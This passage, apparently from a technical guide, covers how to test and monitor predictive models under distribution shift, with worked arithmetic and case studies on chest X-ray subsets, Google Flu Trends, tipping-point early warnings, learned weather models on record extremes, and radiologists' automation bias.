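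The separation is less clear for larger subsets. The correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.98 for the 7,500 chosen by OODSelect. Better models therefore do worse on some hard cases too, but the effect is much weaker when cases are chosen by difficulty alone. Choosing the cases least like the training data, as measured by another network, did not reproduce the effect either.

#### What the figure of 6% to 75% means

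Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. The range comes from the subset sizes in the table. Her claim goes further than the measurements support, because a negative correlation only describes a tendency across hundreds of models. At a correlation of −0.46, many models with good average scores still do well on the subset, and the model with the best average need not be the worst there.

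The size of a subset also overstates how many cases reverse the models' ranking. Suppose one model is 40 points less accurate than another on 100 of 1,000 new cases, equally accurate on 500 and 25 points more accurate on 400. It is 6 points more accurate overall, but a search for the largest subset on which it is less accurate can take the 100 cases where it does worse, all 500 ties and 159 of the cases where it does better. That subset is 76% of the data, although the model does worse on only 10%. The threshold of −0.3 is stricter than requiring the model to be less accurate, but subsets that meet it can be enlarged in the same way. A correlation also doesn't show how large the loss is, since it can be −0.99 whether the best models lose 1 point or 30.

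#### Whether choosing cases afterwards creates the effect

Anyone who searches 70,000 cases for a subset with a negative correlation will find one by chance, at least for the models used in the search. Testing on held-out models is a good defence against this, because a subset that only fitted the quirks of some models would not produce the same correlation in others. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the researchers selected cases using some families of network and tested them on different families.

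Salaudeen and colleagues did not hold out any cases, however. The final correlations are for the same X-rays that the program had selected, so they don't show that the next patient with similar features would be at risk. Mislabelled cases could also explain the negative correlations. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "diseased", a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, which would produce a negative correlation in held-out models too. Salaudeen and colleagues treat the comparison with hard cases as evidence against this explanation, but the correlations for the larger hard subsets don't fully rule it out. Experts could settle the matter by relabelling a few hundred of the selected cases.

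The best evidence that the subsets reflect something real is that their members share features. One label for conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, and the two groups also differed in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with those lung-lining conditions. However, the differences in makeup are modest for a subset that contains most of the data, and AI models gave inconsistent results when asked to describe the subsets of photographs.

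OODSelect is more useful for finding suspicious groups than for estimating how many people a model will fail. A developer who finds such a group should define it with a rule that anyone can apply, such as "patients with a condition of the lung lining", and score the model on new patients who fit the rule. Most developers can't train the thousands of models that OODSelect needs. A simpler start is to take two candidate models, list the cases that only the lower-scoring one gets right, and look for what those cases have in common.

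Salaudeen and colleagues also tested public models that match images with text, without training them for the tasks. The correlations on the selected subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as robustness, because both sets were in-distribution for those models if their training data included the public images, and neither was otherwise.

### Simple baselines

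A score also needs a baseline for comparison. If 97% of records belong to one category, a rule that always predicts that category is 97% accurate. More useful baselines include predicting that nothing will change, using only the single best variable, and fitting a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) describes the design. The researchers divided the area around each earthquake into cells and labelled a cell 1 if it had at least one aftershock and 0 otherwise. For each cell, the network received 12 numbers calculated from the estimated change in stress underground. It had six hidden layers of 50 units each and 13,451 parameters in total.

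A model with two parameters did as well, according to Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*. They added up the absolute sizes of the stress components in a cell, took the logarithm x and fitted

P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x))

This gave an AUC of 0.85, about the same as the network's. Replacing the calculated stress with two measured quantities, the distance from the earthquake and the average slip along the fault, raised the AUC to 0.86.

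Someone who only needs a map of likely aftershocks could use either model, but the result undermines the idea that the network had learned something about stress that simpler methods miss. A rule based on little more than closeness to a big earthquake might explain most of the network's score. For example, suppose that all the aftershocks are in nearby cells and that 70% of the cells without aftershocks are far away. A rule that ranks nearby cells above distant ones, and guesses within each group, has an AUC of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Scoring the models on nearby cells alone would show whether either can do more than separate near from far.

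Ars Technica's *Some AI tools don’t understand biology yet* (2025) describes a test of large pretrained models that predict how a cell responds when researchers alter the activity of two genes at once. Every model had a substantially larger error than a baseline that added together the effects of altering each gene alone. A complex model ought to help when two genes reinforce each other, because the baseline cannot predict such cases, but the article reports that the deep-learning models rarely predicted them.

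Developers should train the baseline on the same data as the complex model and test both on the same split and subgroups. If the complex model scores higher on average but not in every subgroup, the developer should find out where the advantage comes from. A 2-point gain spread across all hospitals is worth having, but the model may be using a shortcut if the gain comes from only one.

### External validation

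External validation tests a finished model on data from a place, time or instrument not represented in the data used to build it. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026, *PLOS Biology*) argues that researchers too often use a benchmark score instead. A benchmark score predicts the error rate in use only if the test images vary in the same way as the images the model will process. For wildlife cameras, the test images would have to cover every combination of distance, angle, background and passing animal, which no dataset can do.

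A network trained on more than 3 million camera images from 18 studies across the United States was about 97% accurate on images from those studies. On other datasets from the same region, its accuracy fell as low as about 36%. In work on flocks of birds, the models with the best benchmark scores for locating birds' body parts were not the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand.

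O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside narrow settings. This is too sweeping, because Miller and colleagues' results show that benchmarks often rank models correctly even when every score drops. The conclusion does hold for the scores themselves, so a user who wants to know whether a model will be right 97% or 36% of the time has to test it on local data. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that journals require links to preview tools, web pages where readers can run a model on their own labelled images. Trying a few images is a convenient way to reject a bad model, but it gives only weak evidence that a model is good. If a model gets 18 of 20 images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Hospitals often can't upload patients' images to a public site, so they would have to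 run the model on their own computers.

#### What to hold out

Before testing, the developer should freeze the whole system, including the data preparation steps and any alarm threshold, and write down the lowest acceptable score for each subgroup. In the test itself, the number of sites matters more than the number of records. If accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over two hospitals has a standard error of at least 3.5 points, however many patients each contributes. With ten hospitals, that minimum falls to about 1.6 points.

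Testing at a small number of sites can also miss a serious fault. If the model fails at one hospital in five, it will work at both of two randomly chosen hospitals 64% of the time, and at all of ten 11% of the time. When only two or three sites are available, they should differ as much as possible from the training sites in ways that matter, such as equipment, patients and working habits.

Varying one thing at a time helps explain a poor result. If a new hospital also has a new scanner, a poor result there doesn't show which is responsible. Testing at a new hospital with a familiar scanner, and at a familiar hospital with a new scanner, would separate the two effects. Some of the test data should also come from after the training period, as a first check on whether the pattern lasts.

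#### How many cases each subgroup needs

For an expected accuracy p and a margin of error m, the number of cases is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 points takes 138 cases, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 3,460. Each subgroup needs this many cases of its own. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the records, a random sample needs 6,900 records to include 138 from it. To measure how often the model detects a disease that 5% of the subgroup has, the 138 cases must all be patients with the disease, which takes about 138,000 records.

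Collecting extra cases from the rare subgroup takes much less effort, but the developer must then weight each subgroup's results by its real share when calculating the overall average. Testing many subgroups also requires wider margins, just as searching over many variables requires a stricter threshold. With 20 subgroups, keeping the chance of any misleading interval to about 5% without widening the margins raises the number of cases needed per subgroup from 138 to about 330.

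The results should include subgroups that are too small for a precise estimate of the error rate. If the model makes no errors in 30 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The developer should report that upper limit or state that the model is untested for that subgroup, and should not merge the cases into a larger group, where readers could no longer see them separately.

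#### What to report

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray ask researchers to publish the test images, the conditions under which the model should work and any known exceptions, so that users can compare those conditions with their own. A useful report also gives the number of cases, the accuracy, the margin of error and the simple baseline's score for every site and subgroup, including the ones where the model did badly. It includes the number of models the developer tried on the external data.

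If the model fails and the developer uses the external data to repair it, the repaired model needs a test at another site. Even if a model passes, a new user should label a sample of local records before relying on it. A sample of 138 records would be enough to distinguish the camera network's overall 97% from its 36%, but far too small to reveal a failure in 2% of cases.

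## Testing whether a pattern survives change in the system

A model that passes external validation can still fail a year later, because the system it describes keeps changing. For example, if people start to use a search engine differently, the relation between searches and illness can change in every region at once. Testing the model in more regions beforehand would not have revealed the problem. This problem has affected flu estimates, warnings of tipping points and weather forecasts, each in a different way.

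### Google Flu Trends

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures appear one to two weeks late. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from searches with a delay of about a day. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They took 50 million common searches, measured how well each one alone tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions from 2003 to 2007, and ranked them. They then added searches from the top of the list until the combined estimate stopped improving, which left 45. The final model was a simple one:

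log-odds(P) = b₀ + b₁ × log-odds(Q)

P is the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of all searches that used one of the 45 chosen queries.

David Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, point out that this search compared 50 million candidates with only 1,152 data points. Those points were weekly figures from nine regions that went through the same few winters, so they held much less evidence than 1,152 independent points would. Anything that peaks in winter would match them well. Searches about high school basketball were among the 100 best matches, though not among the final 45.

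Ginsberg and colleagues tested the model on data from 2007 and 2008 that they had kept out of training. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across the nine regions. This was a proper test on later data, but flu came at about the usual time that winter, so a model that mostly detected winter would also have passed.

In the spring of 2009, a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread through North America outside the normal season, and Flu Trends missed the first wave. Lazer and colleagues describe the original version as "part flu detector, part winter detector". A 2011 study by Samantha Cook and colleagues from Google and the CDC found that searches changed during the pandemic, particularly searches about flu complications, which the original model relied on. Google updated the model later in 2009.

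The updated model erred in the opposite direction. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, they were more than double the CDC's figures. The correlation Google used to validate the first version cannot detect this kind of error, because estimates exactly twice the true figures correlate with them perfectly. Developers who need accurate values as well as accurate rises and falls should also measure the size of the error.

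Lazer and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a simple forecast based on the CDC's older figures and the time of year. Flu Trends was off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, and the simple forecast by 0.31. Adding the Flu Trends estimates to the simple forecast cut its error by about a quarter, to 0.23, so the searches still held useful information. When Flu Trends was too high one week, it was usually too high the next, so regularly comparing it with the CDC's delayed figures could have corrected much of the bias.

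Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to the search engine contributed to the overestimates. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could lead people to make more flu-related searches without any change in illness. If such searches rose by half, Q would rise by half, and the estimate would also rise by about half because b₁ is near 1. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because outsiders could not see the search logs. Alarming news coverage may also have increased searches in the 2012–13 season, but it is a poor explanation for two years of overestimates.

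The two failures call for different tests. The 2009 model had learned the season along with the disease, and a developer could have tested for this with existing records. For example, the 2003–04 season peaked around December, while the next few peaked in February or March, so leaving the early season out of training would have been a harder test than adding one more typical winter. Splitting the old data differently could not have revealed the effect of a feature Google had not yet built.

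### How systems slow down before a tipping point

With tipping points, the developer expects the system to change and wants a warning beforehand. Most warnings rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point. A common analogy is a ball in a bowl that becomes shallower as conditions worsen, so the ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom after a push.

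Let a be the recovery rate. After one time step, a fraction e^−a of any deviation remains, so

next deviation = e^−a × current deviation + new shock

If the shocks are independent, e^−a is also the lag-one autocorrelation. When the recovery rate a falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the autocorrelation therefore rises from 0.61 to 0.90. With shocks of constant strength, the variance is proportional to 1/a, so it rises fivefold.

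A model of a harvested population by the ecologist Robert May shows the whole sequence. If x is the population as a share of the maximum that its habitat can support, and h is the rate of harvesting, then x changes at the rate

x(1 − x) − h x² / (0.01 + x²)

Setting this to 0 gives the population at which growth and harvest balance. For a population that starts large, the table shows this level and the recovery rate and autocorrelation at that level.

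| Harvesting rate h | Population (% of maximum) | Recovery rate | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 82 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.20 | 73 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.26 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.27 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The population collapses just above 0.26. The autocorrelation rises well before that but drops back to normal after the collapse, because the small remaining population is also stable.

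#### False alarms

Other changes also raise the autocorrelation. The formula above assumes independent shocks, but real shocks often persist, as when one dry year follows another. If the shocks have a lag-one autocorrelation of ρ, the autocorrelation of the system is

(e^−a + ρ) / (1 + e^−a ρ)

Suppose the recovery rate stays at 0.5 and ρ rises from 0 to 0.66. The system's autocorrelation then rises from 0.61 to 0.90, as it would if the recovery rate had fallen to 0.1. If the individual shocks keep the same variance, the system's variance also more than doubles, so checking that both indicators rise does not rule out this error. A developer would have to measure the shocks separately, for example from rainfall records.

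Changes in measurement can have the same effect. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging a growing number of records can raise the autocorrelation of pure noise series. Suppose, with invented figures, that each record combines the same signal, which has an autocorrelation of 0.9, with independent measurement error of equal variance. One record then has an autocorrelation of 0.45 and an average of nine has 0.81, though the signal is unchanged. The variance falls in this case, which is a clue that the rise in autocorrelation comes from the averaging. But a widely used dataset of ocean temperature and salinity fills gaps in measurement with a long-term average, so both variance and autocorrelation can rise as more measurements become available.

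Even true slowing is not always followed by a collapse. Rietkerk and colleagues simulated the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, with strong and then weak versions of the feedback that can make it collapse. As fresh water entered the ocean, all the standard indicators rose significantly in both versions, but only the one with strong feedback had a tipping point, while the other changed smoothly and reversibly. They also note that tipping points are common in simple climate models and much less common in complex ones, so the existence of a tipping point needs separate evidence.

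Some systems tip without slowing down first. A large enough shock can push a stable system into another state (noise-induced tipping), or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up (rate-induced tipping). *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of early-warning methods, lists four assumptions behind the standard approach: the system is stable and approaches the threshold slowly, the shocks are small and simple, the data are good and frequent enough, and the conditions keep changing in the same direction. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the result can be false alarms or missed events, and it is often unclear how to check whether they hold.

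Du Plessis and colleagues also argue that a warning needs a deadline before anyone can measure its skill. A warning that an ice sheet is approaching a tipping point can't turn out to be wrong unless it gives a time limit, such as 30 years. How certain a warning has to be depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed event would cause. Because tipping points are rare, even an accurate method can produce mostly false alarms.

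### A network trained on simulated tipping points

Too few real tipping points have good records for a neural network to learn from them directly. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) trained a network on simulations instead. They relied on the mathematical result that, close to many kinds of tipping point, even complicated systems behave in one of a few simple ways. If the simulations cover these behaviours, the network might recognise them in a system it was not trained on.

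The researchers generated thousands of random systems, each with two interacting variables, and searched them for three types of threshold, which mathematicians call bifurcations. At a fold, the system jumps to a different state, like May's population. At a Hopf bifurcation it starts to oscillate, and at a transcritical one it usually changes smoothly. In one simulation of each pair, a condition moved steadily towards the threshold, and in the other it stayed fixed. The network received only the data from before the transition and had to identify which of the three types, if any, was coming. The researchers trained one version on 500,000 series of 500 points each and another on 200,000 series of 1,500 points. They replaced a random stretch at the start of each series, and sometimes also at the end, with zeros, so that both versions also learned from stretches of data as short as 50 points.

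The longer version achieved an F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of true cases it found, of 88% on new simulations of the kind it was trained on. Bury and colleagues also compared the network with variance and autocorrelation in eight tests, using three models from ecology and epidemiology and three sets of real data. The network did much better than both in six of the tests. It only matched autocorrelation on past climate changes, and no method did much better than guessing on the number of infected people in a disease model.

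The three sets of real data are not equally strong evidence. The researchers had no comparable records without a transition for the climate data or for the Mediterranean sediment, which shows when the deep water lost its oxygen. They generated artificial ones instead, by fitting a simple autocorrelated process to the first fifth of each real record. In both sets, the real series were exactly the ones with a transition, so any other difference between real and artificial series, such as uneven dating of the sediment, could have affected the scores. The 26 sediment series also came from only eight events.

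The third dataset avoids this problem. It came from an experiment in which a heated wire in a tube of moving air started to produce a loud, steady sound once the voltage was high enough. The comparison series were recordings from the same tube at constant voltage. The network beat both standard indicators here too, although it rated the correct type of transition only slightly more likely than the others. Bury and colleagues had chosen all three datasets because earlier studies reported slowing in them, so the tests provide little evidence about systems in which slowing is absent or hard to see.

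#### The smoothing filter

Before training, the researchers removed slow trends from every simulated series with Lowess, a filter that fits a smooth curve using a moving window, here 20% of the series. They gave the network only the fluctuations around that curve.

Dablander and Bury (2022), in *Deep learning for tipping points*, showed that the network needed data that had gone through the filter used in training. They simulated steady autocorrelated series with no trend and no approaching threshold. A scientist might reasonably leave such series unfiltered, but the network then classified them as approaching a tipping point. Removing trends with a Gaussian filter, which is also common, only partly helped.

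A likely reason is that a steady autocorrelated series contains slow swings. Lowess had removed such swings from the training series that had no transition, so the network's training examples of large, slow swings came mostly from series close to a threshold. The network needed this filter to work, but nobody had stated that requirement. The filter is not strictly a shortcut, because the researchers applied it to every series and it could not reveal the label. The original sediment and climate tests used Gaussian filters, so their results may not reflect what the network can do with Lowess.

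Bauch and Anand, two of the network's developers, accept the finding in *Reply to Dablander and Bury*. They write that the network had learned features of the filter as well as of tipping points, and compare this to image models that mistake a cat for a dog when one pixel changes. They recommend using the same filter in training, testing and application, and would rather use computing power to simulate more types of threshold and shock than to train with several filters. This is sensible for anyone who controls the whole process, but it doesn't help someone who downloads the network and applies it to data that another team has already smoothed.

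#### Newer methods

Grohganz, Bury and colleagues followed that advice in *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, a 2026 preprint. They reused the fold and no-transition simulations with the original filter and trained a network to distinguish only those two. Because such a network has no category for other types of transition, they added a check that flags inputs unlike its training data, mainly to catch smooth transitions that it would otherwise misclassify as folds. Some of their results on ancient climate records still depended on the length of network they used and the length of the period they examined before the transition.

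A different approach is to give a model examples from the system it will be applied to. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, built a model that takes up to three earlier runs of a system along with the new record and adapts its prediction to them without further training. It outputs the relative distance to the threshold, from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the threshold). They trained it on about a million tasks from about 120,000 simulated systems, and report that across 14 test systems it detected transitions earlier and more accurately than standard indicators and several earlier networks, including Bury's.

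All the simulated thresholds were of the same three types as before, but Sevinchan and colleagues report that the model also works for types of tipping it was not trained on, including rate-induced tipping. This would be a considerable advance if it holds up. A system can undergo rate-induced tipping without losing stability, so there may be no threshold to measure distance from, and a useful score has to reflect something else. It could reflect the system lagging behind its changing conditions, or merely the conditions changing quickly. One could distinguish these explanations by comparing the model's scores on runs that tip with its scores on runs in which conditions change almost as fast but nothing tips.

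Other researchers try to predict where the threshold is. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, gave a network both the state of a system and the changing condition, such as the light on a population of bacteria. Its predicted thresholds had an average error of about 9% on simulated series and about 4% in experiments with bacteria and with a heated tube like the one above. But the tube's threshold depended on how fast the voltage rose. The sound started at 1.72 volts when the voltage rose by 20 millivolts per second and at 1.87 volts when it rose by 60. A threshold estimated under slow change may therefore be wrong under fast change, and the climate is now changing faster than in most of the records researchers use to study its past.

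### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Learned weather models, trained on decades of past weather data, use the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later, then repeat the step to forecast several days ahead. Physics-based models calculate each step from equations for the motion of air, heat and water. The best learned models now match or beat the best physics-based ones on average scores, but the strongest storms are so rare that they hardly affect those scores.

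In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model. They trained one on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and the other on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five grades. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which were stronger than any in the second version's training data.

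The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the usual score did not reveal the problem. But the version trained without strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms. It predicted that a storm would form but consistently underestimated its strength. It had learned from many weaker cyclones, which obey the same laws of physics, but it did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones.

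The researchers also trained versions of the model on data that excluded strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal the region, so the model could have learned that strong storms do not occur there. Apparently it had learned at least part of what makes a cyclone intensify and could apply it in a different basin.

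A second study by members of the same team examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, when rainfall was twice the highest in the training data for that region. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to similar or stronger storms elsewhere in the training data and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones. A model trained on global data may therefore have examples of an event that is unprecedented in one city. A developer with data from only one hospital or country can't rely on this, because the training data has no examples from elsewhere.

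In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared learned and physics-based models on a broader set of extremes, covering places and times where heat, cold or wind exceeded the record in the training period. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models tended to forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and the errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

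Scoring forecasts only on extremes that happened can unfairly favor a model that predicts extremes too often. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the learned models predicted too few records, which supports their conclusion. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may do better. Google DeepMind later trained a cyclone model partly on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, and Ars Technica reported that it forecast storm tracks in the 2025 Atlantic season more accurately than leading physics-based models. This is compatible with Sun's result, because the model had strong storms to learn from.

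Physics-based models can also fail in new situations, because they approximate processes too small to simulate directly, such as the formation of individual clouds, with formulas that scientists have adjusted to past observations. But the equations for the motion of air still apply in a record storm, while a learned model has no such guarantee unless its developers build one in.

### How to test for change

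The first test is to train repeatedly on past data and predict a later period. With 20 years of records, a developer can train on the first 10 years and test on the 11th, then train on the first 11 and test on the 12th, and so on for 10 tests. Plotting the error for each year shows whether the pattern is fading. To find out how long a model stays usable without retraining, the developer can also train it once on the first 10 years and score it on each later year. Each test should also score a simple forecast based on recent values and the season, because that comparison revealed the weakness of Flu Trends.

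The difficulty of these tests depends on the years they cover, so the developer should also hold out whole regimes, meaning periods or groups of cases in which the system behaves differently. For a model of the economy, the developer could train on three recessions and test on a fourth. The developer must also remove related records from the training data, such as those from the months leading up to the fourth recession, or the model will still learn about that recession from them.

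A developer learns more by removing a regime from the training data in two ways, as Sun and colleagues did. For example, an economist could first remove one country's recessions and then every country's. A model that passes the first test but fails the second can apply what it learned from recessions in other countries, but it needs those examples. With few regimes to test, even a perfect record is weak evidence. A model that fails in half of all recessions still has a 6% chance of passing four out of four recession tests.

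#### Varying the preparation of the data

The developer should then change every preparation step that has more than one reasonable option, including the filter, the window length and the method for filling gaps. Retraining the model with each option shows whether the pattern itself depends on the preparation, while changing the preparation only for new data, without retraining, shows what happens if a user does not follow the instructions.

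Filtering can have large effects even on simple indicators. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (2025) analysed its time series with and without a Gaussian filter. Filtering made the trends look stronger and reversed their direction, so the same data could have supported opposite conclusions. The researchers reported the unfiltered results, reasoning that the series were short and had no seasonal pattern to remove.

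*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* tested five types of warning method with different ways of preparing the data, and found that each type did best with a different preparation. The researchers wanted a best case for each method, so they chose the settings that gave the most correct predictions for lakes known to have changed state. This is a fair way to show that even the best case is poor, but it would be a bad way to estimate how well a method will do on the next lake, because nobody can choose settings to match an outcome they don't yet know.

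Developers should also test every version on steady series, generated with the same autocorrelation as the real data and prepared in the same way, and count the alarms. If a method is supposed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time but does so 40% of the time, this test reveals the fault before the method is run on real data. It would have exposed the network's dependence on Lowess.

#### Simulating plausible changes

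A simulation can include changes that the records do not. The developer starts with a realistic simulation of the system, changes one condition at a time and records when the model begins to fail. For a tipping-point warning, these changes could include more persistent shocks, faster change in the conditions, fewer measurements and a system that slows down without tipping. In the earlier example, the developer could raise the autocorrelation of the shocks from 0 to 0.66 to see how easily persistent shocks cause a false alarm.

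For a system like Flu Trends, the developer can simulate increases of 20%, 50% and 100% in searches with no change in illness. The model would overestimate illness in each case. Testing cannot prevent this, but it would show the developer how large a change in search behaviour makes the estimates useless. The simulation also needs to be checked against real data, since a model can pass only because the simulation left out the conditions that would make it fail.

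#### Stating where the model applies

Researchers should use the results to write down a range of conditions. For Bury's network, these might be between 50 and 1,500 evenly spaced measurements, trends removed with Lowess at a span of 20%, one condition that changes slowly and steadily, small independent shocks, and a system near a stable state before the change begins. Most of these conditions come from how the researchers generated the training data. They are close to the four assumptions in Du Plessis and colleagues' review, so training a network on such simulations builds those assumptions into it.

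Software can automatically check some of these conditions, such as the number of measurements or whether an input resembles the training data, but not all of them. When Google changed its search engine, the relation between search counts and flu changed, but each week's counts could still look like those of a bad flu week. A test for unusual inputs could easily have missed the change.

### States that nobody has observed

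All of these tests use either past data or a simulation. A held-out recession is new to the model, but the developer already knows how it went. A simulation contains only the mechanisms its designers thought of. Two models can pass every test equally well and still make opposite predictions about a state the system has never been in, with no observation to show which is right.

May's population shows how abruptly a pattern can fail. Suppose a developer knows the population at harvesting rates of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and fits a quadratic curve through the three values. At a rate of 0.26, the curve predicts a population at 55% of the maximum. The true level is 50%, so the curve passes a test on new, more extreme data with an error of 5 points. At a rate of 0.27, the curve predicts 51%, but the true level is 4%.

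Rising autocorrelation might have given the developer reason to stop at 0.25, if the shocks were simple and the harvesting had increased slowly. But it would not have shown what would follow, since a fold can lead an ecosystem to either a collapsed state or a healthy one, as Bury and colleagues note. Someone who knew the equation for the harvest could calculate the collapse without observing it, which is the main advantage of a well-tested theory over a pattern in data. No such equation exists for much of an economy or a hospital, so the model's stated range must not extend beyond the observations.

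## Why speed and scale hide errors in use, and how to monitor for them

Once a model is in use, somebody has to notice when conditions move outside the range its developer tested. This gets harder as the model gets faster and gains users. People can check only a small share of its answers, may not learn the true outcomes for months, and tend to trust the model when they do check. If many organisations use the same model or similar ones, they make the same mistakes at the same time.

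### More answers than anyone can check

A reviewer who needs two minutes per record would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work, to check the million records in the earlier scanner example. AI agents that fit 100 versions of an analysis in 15 minutes leave reviewers even further behind. Reviewers therefore check samples, usually random ones.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a fault in a small subgroup. In the scanner example, accuracy fell from 97% to 60% in 2% of the records, which raised the overall error rate from 3% to 3.74%. In a random sample of 200 records, the reviewer would find about 7.5 errors instead of 6. The standard deviation of that count is about 2.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the reviewer would need to check about 3,500 random records,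 which would take nearly 120 hours.

Checking 20 records from the unusual scanner would take 40 minutes and would show about 8 errors if the fault is present, compared with 0.6 if it is not. If the reviewer raises an alarm at three or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is 2% and the chance of missing the fault is below 1%.

This assumes that somebody knew which subgroup to check. With 20 candidate subgroups, the reviewer could check 20 records from each, or 400 in total. If the threshold is raised to four errors, the chance of any false alarm stays at about 5%, and the check still detects the scanner fault 98% of the time. The reviewer should also keep taking a random sample, because only that sample covers subgroups nobody has listed.

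### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Reviewers need the true outcome to check the model's answer. Suppose the system processes 10,000 records a day and true outcomes arrive after 90 days. The scanner fault adds about 74 errors a day, so about 6,700 extra errors accumulate before the first outcome arrives.

Some outcomes are never observed. A bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Hospitals have a similar problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used a standard definition that counts a case only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both miss a case, the records show a correct prediction of no sepsis. Like the health costs in Obermeyer's study, the label partly records what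 the hospital did.

#### When predictions change the data

Acting on predictions can also distort the recorded outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients get an alert and 1,000 don't, and 100 in each group have the disease, so the alerts carry no information. If doctors test 90% of the patients with alerts and 50% of the others, the hospital records 90 cases in the first group and 50 in the second. The alerts look informative, and a model retrained on those records will learn to repeat the alerts.

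Effective treatment distorts the data in the opposite direction. Suppose patients with a certain set of symptoms have a 30% risk of dying, and an alert leads to treatment that halves it. A model retrained on the new records will learn that the risk is 15%. If it then stops flagging those patients and doctors stop treating them early, the risk returns to 30%.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. A large effect is less likely because they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model's launch, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from an older model. But the alerts could still have influenced which patients were labeled as having sepsis without changing the overall rate.

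A developer can get cleaner data by running the model before launch without showing anyone its predictions. After launch, the records should show which cases had an alert and what people did about it. Testing a random sample of the cases that had no alert also helps. When the stakes are low, the developer can randomly withhold a few alerts and compare the outcomes.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

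Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

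When the system's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, which shows that experience is only a partial defence. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't measure how large the effect is in ordinary practice.

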